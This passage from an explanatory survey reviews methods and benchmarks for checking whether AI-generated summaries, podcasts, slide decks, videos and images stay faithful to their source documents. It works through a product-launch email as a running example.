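Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. The two models had a kappa of 0.18, which implies that they would have agreed on about 59% of the details by chance alone.

The researchers then wrote a rubric in which graders answer the same questions in a fixed order. An error is graded critical if a competent clinician would do something different because of it, or if it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk. If none of these applies but the error materially weakens the record, it is graded supporting. All other errors are peripheral, and a grader who can't decide picks the lower grade. Using this rubric, two models from different families agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details.

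The rise can't all be attributed to the rubric, because the second comparison also used different models and a different set of details. When the researchers used the rubric but kept the original, harder way of matching details, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement.

Agreement also doesn't show that the grades are correct. A physician who co-wrote the study regraded ten facts that the pipeline had flagged as critical. The physician called only one critical when grading blind, and six after seeing more context. All ten were still clinically relevant, so the flags identified real gaps even where "critical" was too strong a label.

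### Omissions and legitimate shortening

A good summary leaves out most of its source, so a missing fact is not necessarily an error. The crude fact-list checker treated every missing fact as one. It checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. The pipeline has a milder form of the same problem. When the researchers let missing supporting facts trigger a flag as well, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms also rose, to 35.7%.

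The prompt for the single call sensibly instructs the judge to accept a note that merges repeated statements, drops small talk or leaves out symptom details that don't affect care. It also warns about vague mentions that keep a topic but omit what matters about it, such as a note that records a referral but not that it was urgent. "There is a question about the label" would be too vague for the launch email in the same way, because readers couldn't tell from it that Legal has not yet approved the label.

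For the email, the standard already settles which losses matter. Suppose a model turns the email into this brief for the regional sales staff:

> Date: 19 May, moved from 12 May
>
> Reason: faults at two of the five test sites
>
> Label: the new one
>
> Sales channel: probably online only if Legal approves the label after 15 May

The checker takes each claim from the list and looks for it in the brief:

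| Claim | Harm if lost | Does the brief contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new date is 19 May | High | Yes |
| Legal has not yet approved the new label | High | Only by implication, in the last line |
| The launch will probably be online only if approval comes after 15 May | High | Yes |
| The old date was 12 May | Medium | Yes |
| Faults at two of the five sites caused the delay | Low | Yes |
| The budget stays at £40,000 | None | No |

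Leaving out the budget is a legitimate way to shorten the brief for the sales staff. The label's missing approval status is harder to judge. A checker that accepts implied information will pass the brief, because the last line makes sense only if approval is still pending. But someone who looks up the label before packing samples will read "the new one" and pack it. The answer to the more specific question "Does the label line say that Legal has not yet approved it?" is clearly no.

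A fact list can also help repair a text. Hossain and colleagues had a model extract the medical concepts from a transcript and find those missing from a draft note. They then gave a model each missing concept, with up to two quoted passages from the transcript, and told it to add a short sentence wherever the passages supported one. Measured by individual claims, the share of the clinician's content included in the notes rose by up to 7.08 percentage points.

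However, their system doesn't filter the missing concepts by importance, so it can put back details that a good summary should leave out. For the sales brief, the repair list should contain only the label claim, but with the full list the model would also add the budget. The new sentences also need to be checked against the source, because a model told to add something can get it wrong.

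## Checking podcasts, slides and videos made from documents

A checker can compare a written report directly with its source, but a narrated video has a script, a voice, on-screen text and pictures, and any of these can depart from the source while the others stay correct. If the narrator says that the legal department has not yet approved a label while the screen shows the label with a green tick, a check of the script alone will miss the error.

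Most systems that turn documents into podcasts, slides or videos write an intermediate script first. Many open-source podcast systems skip that step. *PodEval* (2025), a test suite for podcast audio, describes most of them as speech engines that read aloud a text they are given, so the only errors they can add are mistakes in reading it. A slide generator plans an outline, writes a description of each page and then renders the page. A video generator adds narration to slides or sends short prompts to a model that generates footage. The footage model usually receives only the prompt, so it can't correct a prompt that misreports the document.

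Consulting the source document during generation helps. Zhao and colleagues built a slide generator that plans the deck from summaries, then looks up passages in the source for each page. When they removed the lookup, the generator's overall score on long documents fell from 6.71 to 5.25 out of 10.

### Podcast scripts scored turn by turn

The most detailed podcast study, which Dutta and colleagues published in July 2026, checks scripts but not audio. They collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, with 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources. Five models turned these into dialogues between a host who asks questions and an expert who answers. GPT-4o then read each turn alongside the document and rated its faithfulness from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 5 (faithful). Each script's score is the average of its turns' ratings.

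GPT-4o wrote the most faithful scripts, with an average score of 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5-32B at 3.75 and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B at 3.55. Across all models, academic papers had the lowest average (3.38) and policy documents the highest (4.05). Dutta and colleagues suggest that the models' existing knowledge partly explains the difference. A model has usually been trained on a lot of text about a well-known research topic, so it has more to add, as when NotebookLM mentioned ChatGPT in a podcast about a 2017 paper. The study doesn't test this explanation, and academic papers may just be harder to retell.

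GPT-4o was rating its own scripts here, which could have inflated its score. But Qwen2.5-72B also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own when it was the judge.

To check the GPT-4o judge against human opinion, the researchers had ten people rate 328 turns from 30 of the documents. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.63, which means they account for about 40% of the variation in the human ratings (0.63²). The best of the other metrics, the share of a turn's words that also occur in the document, reached 0.43, and FaithCritic, a model trained to detect unfaithful dialogue, reached 0.15. The judge is therefore useful for comparing models over thousands of turns, but not reliable enough to decide whether a single turn is safe to publish.

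The average also hides single errors. Suppose a podcast has 40 turns, of which 39 score 5 and one scores 1:

(39 × 5 + 1) ÷ 40 = 4.9

The podcast would score higher than every model's average in the study, even if its one bad turn contained the claim that Legal had approved the label. A report on a podcast should therefore give the lowest-scoring turn and the number of turns that scored below 4, along with the average.

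A low score doesn't always mean a false statement. In one of the study's examples, the source is a coursework handout about chemical exposure and recycling, and the podcast conversation drifts into why human impact on the environment matters in general. That would misinform few listeners, so the 3.89 doesn't show how often podcasts mislead people.

Dutta and colleagues rated coverage separately, for each script as a whole. GPT-4o scored 4.81 out of 5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B only 2.75, although LLaMA's faithfulness was close to that of the larger Qwen models. Faithfulness scores alone would not have shown how much LLaMA left out.

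### Rewriting a turn before the next one

The same study tests a repair method called catch-n-repair. To get training examples, the researchers had LLaMA-3.1-70B write scripts, deliberately adding material from outside the document, and rate each turn. They then trained a much smaller model to tell faithful turns from unfaithful ones. This detector checks each new turn as a script is generated. If it flags a turn, the writing model must rewrite it using only facts stated in the document before continuing, so that later turns don't build on invented material.

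On 40 held-out documents, the repair raised GPT-4o's average from 4.2 to 4.4 for the five original domains and from 4.0 to 4.4 for unrelated material such as business practices. Other gains were less certain. Qwen2.5-14B improved by only 0.1 on the original domains, which could be chance because its scores there varied by 0.5 to 0.6 between documents. Its coverage there fell from 3.8 to 3.5, probably because rewritten turns tend to be more cautious.

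The detector is the weak point, with an F1 of 67.3% for unfaithful turns on validation data. It also reads at most about 32,000 tokens, so it may flag a correct turn as unfaithful if the turn is about the last pages of a very long report.

All five writing models date from 2024, and there don't seem to be comparable podcast scores for 2026 models. Current models may well do better, but tests of slide generators from 2026 still find many unsupported claims.

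### Podcasts made from a blank page

A podcast format can require content that the source doesn't have. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, uploaded a one-page blank PDF to NotebookLM and generated 20 podcasts from it. Most sounded convincing. In one, the synthetic hosts read out parts of their instructions, including a requirement to mention a memorable or surprising detail or quotation. In another, a host presented an invented sentence as a quotation from the document: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance."

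The template has a place for a quotation, so the model supplies one even when the source has none. The same error occurs under the examination heading in a clinical note.

Podcasts made from real documents also added content. Rettberg uploaded Norwegian papers from a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen. The podcast's hosts placed the university "here in the US" and described tuition fees as its largest source of income, ahead of government funding. Public universities in Norway charge European students no tuition and get most of their money from the government. When the source was a blog post in African American Vernacular English, the hosts reworded its sentences into standard American English and still presented them as quotations.

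These sources show what errors to look for, but they don't give an error rate because Rettberg chose them to expose the template. Google has also added other podcast formats since then. A checker should search the source for every quotation in the podcast and check that the country, currency and institutions match it. In a podcast about the launch email, for example, the budget could easily turn into dollars. The checker should also listen to the audio, since the transcription service Rettberg used couldn't tell the two hosts apart.

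### The Washington Post's failed scripts

In December 2025, The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which makes personalised audio from the newspaper's reporting. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported on internal tests before the launch. Testers marked each script as publishable or not, and in three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

These figures need some care because the testers had instructions to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, as the company wanted a full list of problems. A script can also be unpublishable for reasons other than faithfulness, and Tani gives no breakdown. Even so, small error rates add up here as they did with the newsletters. If each statement had an independent 3% chance of being unpublishable, about 70% of 40-statement scripts would fail, while a turn-by-turn average would still look excellent. The pass/fail test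 is better for a newspaper because a single invented quotation can require a correction.

Staff reported such quotations in the finished podcasts, along with misattributed quotations and mispronounced words. Sometimes the tool presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. This loses the original attribution, as when the senator's opinion about TikTok was stated as fact, but it also wrongly attributes the opinion to the publisher.

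The company's review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much, yet the product team recommended launching with a label warning of possible errors. Semafor's *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reports that some on the product side considered such errors normal while a feature is still in testing. The label does little to help listeners, who can't tell which quotations are invented. In May 2026, the Me, Myself, and AI episode *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* still presented the podcasts as an experiment, and the newspaper doesn't seem to have published any later test results.

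### Tracing the claims on a slide

UniPPTBench, the slide benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, traces the claims on each slide back to the source. For long documents, its faithfulness score is the share of claims that the source fully supports, expressed on a ten-point scale. Its coverage score can weight key points differently and gives half credit for points that a deck only partly covers.

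The sources for the 32 long-document tasks average about 128 pages. Zhao and colleagues also had three people with slide design experience rank decks by overall quality on a small sample of the tasks. The table shows four commercial systems and some human-made decks. All scores are out of 10, and the ranks are among nine systems.

| Slide maker | General quality | Key points covered | Claims supported | Human rank |
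|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 9.49 | 9.55 | 6.26 | 1 |
| NotebookLM | 8.33 | 7.47 | 3.88 | 2 |
| Skywork | 7.13 | 5.11 | 3.83 | 3 |
| Kimi | 6.96 | 9.48 | 8.28 | 4 |
| People | 9.20 | 9.39 | 10.00 | Not ranked |

People preferred the decks from NotebookLM and Skywork to those from Kimi, although the judge found support for 83% of the claims in Kimi's decks and fewer than 40% of those in the NotebookLM and Skywork decks. The sample is too small for the exact ranks to be reliable, but the mismatch is plausible because someone comparing two decks sees the design at once and would need hours to trace the claims through 128 pages.

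NotebookLM's score of 3.88 may be too low, because a judge that misses the relevant passage in a long source will mark a correct claim as unsupported. The human decks' perfect score suggests that this doesn't happen very often, but Zhao and colleagues scored only a subset of those decks, and a perfect 10 is itself surprising because human presenters often add their own context. A second judge, based on GPT, ranked the systems in nearly the same order, which supports the ranking more than the exact percentages.

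The benchmark scores pictures on slides separately, using a different set of tasks. A picture gets full marks for alignment if it supports the claims on its slide, half marks if it is merely relevant and none if it is decorative. Chart fidelity measures whether a chart keeps its values, labels and comparisons. A system can choose the right chart for a slide and still distort it. NotebookLM scored 8.83 for alignment, compared with 3.87 for Manus and 3.12 for Kimi, but only 6.00 for chart fidelity, where Manus scored 8.40 and Kimi 8.00.

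General quality scores are poor at detecting lost content. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately damaged slide decks that Manus had made from several documents, coverage of the sources fell by 11.75%, but the general quality score fell by only 0.23%.

### Errors per slide and errors per deck

*SLIDELAB* (Vats, Sharma and Wang, 2026) counts errors instead of supported claims. Its evaluator, ConfArena, simulates a conference talk. A model given the research paper checks each slide against it and records unsupported claims, wrong numbers and invented visuals as grounding errors. Other model calls act as audience members who see only the slides and ask questions when something is unclear.

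With GPT-5.4 as the evaluator and 100 papers as sources, the average ranged from 0.71 to 2.08 grounding errors per slide. The decks differ in length, so the errors per deck, calculated here from the average lengths, give a slightly different picture:

| System | Grounding errors per slide | Slides per deck | Grounding errors per deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlideLab | 0.71 | 19.4 | About 14 |
| Manus | 1.81 | 14.2 | About 26 |
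| Kimi Slides | 1.48 | 19.7 | About 29 |
| DeepPresenter | 2.08 | 18.5 | About 38 |

Kimi does better than Manus per slide but slightly worse per deck. The count per slide is fairer for comparing systems, but someone correcting a deck before a talk needs the count per deck.

Vats and colleagues developed both SlideLab and the evaluator that ranks it first, but people in a blind comparison also preferred SlideLab's decks for 23 of 30 papers. In SlideLab's last step, a model checks the finished slides against the paper for unsupported claims and wrong numbers. By GPT-5.4's count, about 14 errors per deck remain after this step, so a final automatic check doesn't replace a human one.

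The ranking in the table changed in another run on 30 papers, with Gemini-3.8-Flash as the evaluator. Kimi had the fewest grounding errors per slide (1.16) and SlideLab came second (1.24). For this run, Vats and colleagues also changed the models inside SlideLab and used a different set of papers, so the new evaluator isn't necessarily the cause.

Vats and colleagues also put one false number into each of 15 decks and reran several evaluators. ConfArena's count of grounding errors rose, but two established benchmarks, PresentBench and SlidesGen-Bench, did not detect the false numbers.

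### Generated footage and its prompt

The usual check for generated video compares it with the prompt. *FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that breaks the prompt into facts, turns each fact into a yes/no question and has a model answer the questions from the video. The method also records which facts depend on others, as a sign being red depends on there being a sign.

Suppose the prompt for a shot in the launch video is "five buildings, two of them with red warning signs". The questions could be:

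1. Are there buildings?
2. Are there five of them? (Depends on 1)
3. Are there warning signs?
4. Do exactly two buildings have one? (Depends on 1 and 3)
5. Are the signs red? (Depends on 3)

If the footage shows five buildings and no signs, the correct score is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. A model might still answer "yes" to the last question because of a red roof, which would raise a plain average to 0.6. Under FIFA, a fact counts only if the facts it depends on are also true, so the score stays at 0.4.

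Separate questions can miss a mix-up. If the prompt asks for a red van at a closed site and a white van at an open one, a video with the vans swapped still contains every object and colour. The method therefore adds questions about whole events, such as "Is a red van parked at a closed site?"

In a test on 60 generated videos, FIFA's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the next best metric. The model that answers the questions was right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has about a one in three chance of answering all five questions above correctly. The videos came from CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, two models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about videos from newer models.

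Jing and colleagues also used the failed questions to write editing instructions, such as "change the door to green", for a video editing model. This raised CogVideoX's average score from 0.55 to 0.61 on 30 prompts. But FIFA produced both the instructions and the scores, so the real improvement may be smaller.

For text-to-video, all the facts come from the prompt, so the score measures a kind of coverage. It misses anything the footage adds, such as smoke over the test sites, and doesn't show whether the prompt was faithful to the document. A newer test, *Loupe* (2026), also gives the judge reference images of real places and objects to check whether verifiable details are shown correctly. That helps when a video has to show a real test site, but it measures factual correctness and can't replace a comparison with the source.

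### Talks in which the topics are right

A narrated talk can mention every point in a paper and still leave viewers unable to explain them. In *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), Mondal, Garimella and colleagues studied this with 140 videos about 20 research papers. Each paper had one talk by a human speaker and six generated versions with deliberate flaws, such as missing background, a confusing order, a rushed pace or slides that didn't match the narration. Viewers who had passed a test of background knowledge watched the videos and answered questions about the papers.

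The automatic evaluator in this study looks at the slides and the narration together. It breaks the answer to each question into a chain of claims taken from the paper. For example, the answer to why a certain training method generalises well has three links: the method trains on whole sentences, this groups sentences better by meaning, and the better grouping helps with new tasks. The evaluator then checks four things:

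- **Presence:** does the video state each claim?
- **Faithfulness:** does the stated claim agree with the paper?
- **Order:** does each claim come after the claims it builds on?
- **Delivery:** does the video give the important claims enough time, explanation and visual support?

One version of the talk mentioned all three links but hurried through the last. Another overstated the effect of the grouping and gave the conclusion first. A third was polished and clear but never said that the grouping helps with new tasks.

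The order score is

order = 1 − (pairs of claims in the wrong order ÷ number of claims²)

With two claims in the wrong order, this gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The score never falls below 0.5, even when a long chain is completely reversed, so 0.75 is worse than it looks.

Mondal and colleagues compared existing generators with human speakers on five of the papers. PPTAgent and Doc2PPT make only slides, so the researchers added synthetic narration.

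| Talk | Presence | Faithfulness | Background explained | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper2Video | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| PPTAgent | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Doc2PPT | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Human speakers | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The generated talks are about as faithful as the human ones by this measure, but far worse at explaining. The human talks score 0.76, so either the speakers misstate about a quarter of the claims or, more plausibly, the evaluator wrongly rejects some of what they say. In both cases, a generated talk that scores 0.75 shouldn't count as 25% wrong.

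This faithfulness score also covers only the claims that the questions need. If a narrator added that engineers had fixed the faults, the score would not fall, because no question asks about a repair. The evaluator found 60% of the cases in which human viewers had complained about unfaithful content, compared with 78% of those in which they had found background missing.

### The same narration with different pictures

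In a related experiment, Mondal, Baghirov and Boyd-Graber (2026, *Helping Figures Tell their Story!*) took recordings of talks in which a speaker explains a diagram, kept the speaker's words and had several systems produce new visuals. Because the words were the same in every version, any difference in the scores comes from the visuals.

MINARD, built by the same researchers who tested it, highlights parts of the original diagram as the narration mentions them. A judge scored each system from 0 to 1 on whether it pointed at the right components while explaining how the method works. MINARD scored 0.79, and two systems that draw animations from code scored 0.17 and 0.15. Veo 3.1 and CogVideoX, which generate footage, scored 0.11 and 0.08.

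The test suits MINARD, which was built for this task, but it also shows a risk for anyone who wants to present a real diagram. A model that generates footage redraws the diagram and can't be expected to keep every box and arrow. When a picture already contains the facts, it is safer to display the original and highlight parts of it than to have a model generate a new one.

The narration also has to come from the right source. When GPT-5 wrote it from the diagram alone, it conveyed 43% of the speaker's main takeaways. MINARD's full writing process, which also uses the paper, raised this to 81%. Faithfulness to the paper and the diagram hardly changed (0.80 against 0.83), so the narration written without the paper was mostly accurate but left out many of the main takeaways.

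### No common measure for different formats

There doesn't seem to be a published study that turns the same documents into a podcast, a slide deck and a video and compares the error rates. The experiment with fixed narration comes closest, but it compares ways of drawing a video. Results from separate studies can't fill the gap, because each study scores something different:

| Study | What it checks | Compared with | Score |
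|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Podcast script | Document | Average rating per turn, from 1 to 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Images of slides | Documents | Supported claims, out of 10 |
| Vats and colleagues | Slides | Research paper | Grounding errors per slide |
| Jing and colleagues | Footage | Prompt | Share of the prompt's facts shown |
| Mondal and colleagues | Slides and narration | Research paper | Required claims stated correctly |

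GPT-4o's podcast scripts scored 3.89 out of 5 and NotebookLM's slides scored 3.88 out of 10. Rescaling wouldn't make these scores comparable, because they count errors differently. A podcast turn with five correct details and one invented one might get a 4, while on a slide the invented detail would count as one unsupported claim in six. The documents, judges and systems also differ.

Nobody can say whether podcasts are less faithful than slides until someone runs a fair test. Such a test would use the same system, 50 documents, list of required claims and judge for every format. It would also have to account for length, because a ten-minute podcast contains many more claims than a ten-slide deck.

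Tests of turning emails or messages into video seem to be missing too. Results for research papers may not carry over, because a system has to cut a paper to fit a talk but may have to add material to a short email to fill a video. The launch email has 43 words, which take about 17 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute. A one-minute video would need more than 100 extra words, with no more content in the email to base them on. Rettberg's blank page is the extreme case. The simplest safeguard is to allow a 20-second video.

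### The launch email as a narrated video

Here is a short video that a system might plausibly make from the email for the regional sales staff:

| Shot | Narration | Text on screen | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The launch has moved from 12 May to 19 May. | New date: 19 May | A calendar with 19 May circled |
| 2 | Two of our five test sites have reported faults. | Faults at 2 of 5 sites | Five buildings, two of them with smoke |
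| 3 | Legal has not yet approved the new label. | New label | The label with a green tick |
| 4 | If approval comes after 15 May, we will probably launch online only. | Online only after 15 May | A closed shop |

The email supports every sentence of the narration, so a turn-by-turn judge should give it 5.0 out of 5, and claim precision is 1.00. The narration covers 6 of the email's 8 claims. It omits the budget, which doesn't matter to the sales staff, and the "because" that linked the faults to the new date. The system lost that word when it gave each fact its own shot.

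The on-screen text does worse, scoring 7.5 out of 10 because only three of the four captions are supported. The fourth, "Online only after 15 May", leaves out the condition and the "probably". The pictures are worse still. The green tick contradicts the email, and the smoke and the closed shop are both on the list of prohibited additions.

A check against the prompts might miss all of this. If the prompt for the third shot was "a product label with a green tick", the picture matches it. The error is in the prompt, and only a comparison with the email will reveal it.

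A person can check such a video in a few minutes. They transcribe the finished audio, copy the on-screen text, briefly describe each picture and put the three side by side, as in the table. Then they compare every entry with the email and look across each row for contradictions between the layers. Even someone who has never seen the email can spot the error in the third row, because the label can't be both approved and not yet approved.

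It is better to keep the new date first, because the sales staff need it most and may stop watching after five seconds. The second shot can then start with "That's because two of our five test sites have reported faults." An evaluator built for scientific talks would rate the video higher if the faults came first, since they explain the new date.

The other repairs are visual. The second shot can use five simple icons, two of them marked. The third needs a plain label with the caption "Not yet approved by Legal". In the fourth, the full sentence should replace both the caption and the image of the closed shop. Someone then has to watch the new version from the start, because regenerating one shot can change the caption timing in the others.

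## Checking images made from text and descriptions made from images

When a person writes the prompt for a picture, the prompt is the source, and a checker can compare the picture with it directly. If a system wrote the prompt from a document, as in the launch video, the picture also has to agree with the document. Most research compares the picture only with the prompt, and several of the methods are no longer adequate for current image models.

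### From one number to a list of questions

CLIPScore (2021) uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings), which are similar when the text describes the image. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (*GenEval*, 2023). It tests reasonably well whether a picture has the right topic, but a wrong count or position hardly changes it, because "two red signs to the left of a van" and "three red signs to the right of a van" have very similar embeddings. CLIP also cuts off prompts after 77 tokens and, according to *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026), is insensitive to whether the text in a picture is correct. CLIPScore is therefore a poor check for infographics, which have long prompts and a lot of text.

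GenEval uses an object detector instead. For the prompt with two signs, the software would find the signs and the van, count the signs, use CLIP to classify their colour, and compare the positions of the boxes around the objects. This shows which part of the prompt failed, but the rules are rigid. For example, the software would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two objects' boxes overlap so much.

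TIFA, also from 2023, turns the prompt into questions for a vision model, much as the FIFA method does for video, and scores the image by the share of answers that match the expected ones. VQAScore, from 2024, uses a single question, "Does this image show [the whole prompt]?" The score is the probability that the vision model assigns to "Yes". VQAScore can rank two nearly correct pictures, but a designer can't tell from a score of 0.6 what to fix.

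### How the old test went out of date

An automatic check can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human judgements of images that eight models had made from the original GenEval prompts. The automatic score was within three points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, it was 75.4%, but people accepted 93.1% of the images.

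The errors also changed the ranking. The open model Bagel scored 78.8% on GenEval, higher than Gemini, but people accepted 87.7% of its images, a smaller share than for Gemini. The detector was trained on photographs that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a table differently, the detector labeled it a bench.

People accepted 96.7% of the images Gemini made from longer, rewritten prompts, which leaves the test little room to measure further progress. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. *SANEval* (2026) found a correlation of −0.03 between GenEval's scores for 500 images and human ratings, which is no better than chance. Its own proposed method reached only 0.22, so replacing the detector doesn't guarantee a good check.

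GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 "atoms" each, meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. By human judgement, the best model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the atoms right but got every atom right in only 35.8% of the prompts. Most of that gap is expected, because if each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the prompts would be fully correct. Models drew objects well but struggled with counts, positions and actions such as one animal chasing another.

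Kamath and colleagues also combined the two question methods into Soft-TIFA, which asks about each atom and records the probability of the right answer. If a picture gets 0.95 for the signs, 0.95 for their colour and 0.10 for their number, the ordinary average is 0.67, but the geometric mean, (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10)^(1/3), is 0.45. The geometric mean is better for judging a whole picture because one low probability lowers it more. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scored a correct picture higher than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

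GenEval 2 separates current models better than the original GenEval. In Kim, Jeon and colleagues' *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (2026), the researchers' own model scores 88 to Qwen-Image's 87 on GenEval and 39.6 to 33.8 on GenEval 2, though for GenEval 2 it reasoned in words before drawing. But GenEval 2 is also starting to become too easy. *CAST* (2026) found that the open model FLUX.2-dev already scored at least 0.95 on 18.8% of GenEval 2's prompts.

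### Infographics with one wrong detail

An infographic has to get numbers, labels, proportions and layout right at once. In January 2026, Tang, Liu and colleagues tested ten image models on this in *IGENBENCH*. They selected 600 infographics of 30 types, including pie charts, bubble maps and flow diagrams, from about 42,000 published ones. For each one, a model described the design and extracted the data, and people corrected both. The image models then received both as a single prompt.

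A language model then turned each sentence of the description into a yes/no question. It added questions based on visualisation experts' requirements, such as whether all the data items appear and whether sizes match the values. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions from the finished picture, with instructions to count anything unclear as a failure.

There are 5,259 questions, or about 8.8 per infographic. If a model passes 90% of them and its errors are independent, the share of fully correct infographics should be 0.90^8.77, or about 0.40. The last column below gives this figure for each model:

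| Model | Questions passed | Infographics fully correct | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Nano Banana | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The real figures are higher because errors cluster in the difficult infographics, but about half of the best model's infographics still had at least one error. In an infographic of the most visited websites, Nano Banana Pro drew 16 bubbles instead of the 15 requested and gave some of them the wrong colour.

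GPT-Image-1.5 passed fewer questions than Seedream 4.5 but made twice as many fully correct infographics. This may be because prompt length affected its results more than any other model's, so it could do well on short prompts and fail badly on long ones. It may also have seen some of the originals in training, which would have helped it get those fully right. On 100 infographics published after the models' release, its question score fell from 0.52 to 0.29, while most of the other models' scores barely changed.

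Data completeness, which means showing every required item and no extra ones, was the hardest category. The ten models averaged 0.21, though some of them were very weak. Nano Banana Pro scored 0.84 on completeness, 0.98 on titles and 0.94 on decoration. The models generally did worse on tasks with more data, so splitting a crowded infographic into two simpler ones should help.

The judge was least reliable on proportions. Its answers differed from people's on 12.1% of the questions about data encoding, mostly because it missed distortions, so the best model's score of 0.86 in that category is probably too high. The answers differed on only 2.5% of the questions about titles and completeness.

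Tang and colleagues also used CLIP to compare each generated infographic with its published original. Nano Banana Pro had passed 90% of the questions and the open model Z-Image-Turbo only 35%, yet both averaged a similarity of 0.80. A generated infographic can evidently look very similar to the original and still get most of the details wrong.

### What newer image models get right

No IGENBENCH scores seem to have been published for image models released since January, but other tests cover parts of the same task. Text has improved most. On *UltraText Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 averages 99.35 out of 100 for rendered text, although only 83.6% of its images are perfect on all six measures. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) tests whether models still get a few key facts right as the amount of surrounding text grows. GPT-Image-2 got 189 of 192 right, and Nano Banana Pro got 191.

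Scientific pictures are harder. In June, *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) gave GPT-Image-2 0.66 out of 1 for following instructions in natural-science illustrations, the highest score in the comparison but only slightly above GPT-Image-1.5's 0.60.

For charts, the most useful figures come from Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ArtChart*, who test charts in decorative styles, such as bars drawn as stacks of books. To score a chart's geometry, software first covers all the text, so that the judge can't simply read the numbers. The judge then estimates the relative sizes of the bars or slices, and a formula compares the estimates with the data. Four recent models had these scores out of 10 on 200 prompts:

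| Model | Chart geometry | Text | Placement of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 8.35 | 6.55 | 9.68 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 6.31 | 6.95 | 9.37 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 6.17 | 8.62 | 8.93 |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 4.62 | 8.33 | 7.70 |

The text scores for GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro are surprisingly low given their results above. Huang and colleagues looked at the images and concluded that a major reason was extra text, which this score penalises. So these models usually spell the requested words correctly but add others. On an infographic, each addition could be a false claim.

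The geometry score also doesn't penalize average errors of up to 0.05 in the proportions, so a chart could score 10 with bars that are visibly too tall.

OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2.5, which *GenOlympiad* (2026) cites, so these figures may already understate what the best models can do.

### Drawing a chart or rendering it from data

When an image model draws a bar chart, nothing forces each bar's height to match its value. A language model can instead write a short program that draws the chart from a table of data. The program calculates each height from its value, and the values stay in the file, where a person or another program can read them exactly. The model can still copy a number wrongly into the table or start the axis at a misleading point, but a checker can find these errors by reading a few lines of code.

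*PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of producing plots within one system for scientific figures. The stages that plan the figure and describe it in words stayed the same, but in the last stage either Gemini 3 Pro wrote plotting code or Nano Banana Pro drew the plot. The drawn plots were easier to read and looked better, but they were less faithful to the data. Nano Banana Pro handled plots with little data well, but in dense ones it invented numbers or repeated elements.

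Zhu and colleagues suggest using image models for simple plots and code for dense ones. That is reasonable if someone checks every plot the image model draws, which takes seconds for a chart with three bars. Code is safer for charts that no one will review, even when the data is simple.

Diagrams of processes are less suited to code because they often need custom shapes and icons. A judge compared each generated diagram with one drawn by a researcher, scoring a tie as 50. Nano Banana Pro scored 43.0 for faithfulness when it worked directly from the text, and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 4.5. In the full system, a step that improves the style of the written plan lowered faithfulness from 39.2 to 30.7, partly because it dropped technical details. Three rounds of comparing the picture with the source and correcting the plan raised it to 45.8. The most common remaining errors were arrows that pointed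 the wrong way or connected the wrong boxes. The correcting model often missed these, so anyone checking a generated diagram should trace every arrow.

Some systems combine both approaches. In Huang and colleagues' system, code draws the chart's bare shape in grey, without any text, and an image model paints over it. The open model Qwen-Image-2512 scored 2.87 for geometry with only a prompt. It scored 7.48 with the grey shape and a general-purpose control module, which makes the model follow a given layout, and 8.06 with a module trained on charts. The researchers built both the system and the benchmark, but the ten people who ranked charts from four methods also put the system first for geometry.

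The grey shape doesn't help every model. GPT-Image-2 scored 8.28 with it and 8.35 without. To get training examples, Huang and colleagues had GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro paint over thousands of such shapes, and about 70% of the results failed the automatic and human checks. Some failed only because they were ugly or hard to read, but the method still needs a lot of checking.

Code can also add the text. *LayerCanvas* (2026) uses an image model to produce the illustrations and then places the words on top as vector text, so they match the words in the file exactly. Together, the two methods suggest using code for an infographic's bars, numbers and words, and an image model for its background and decoration.

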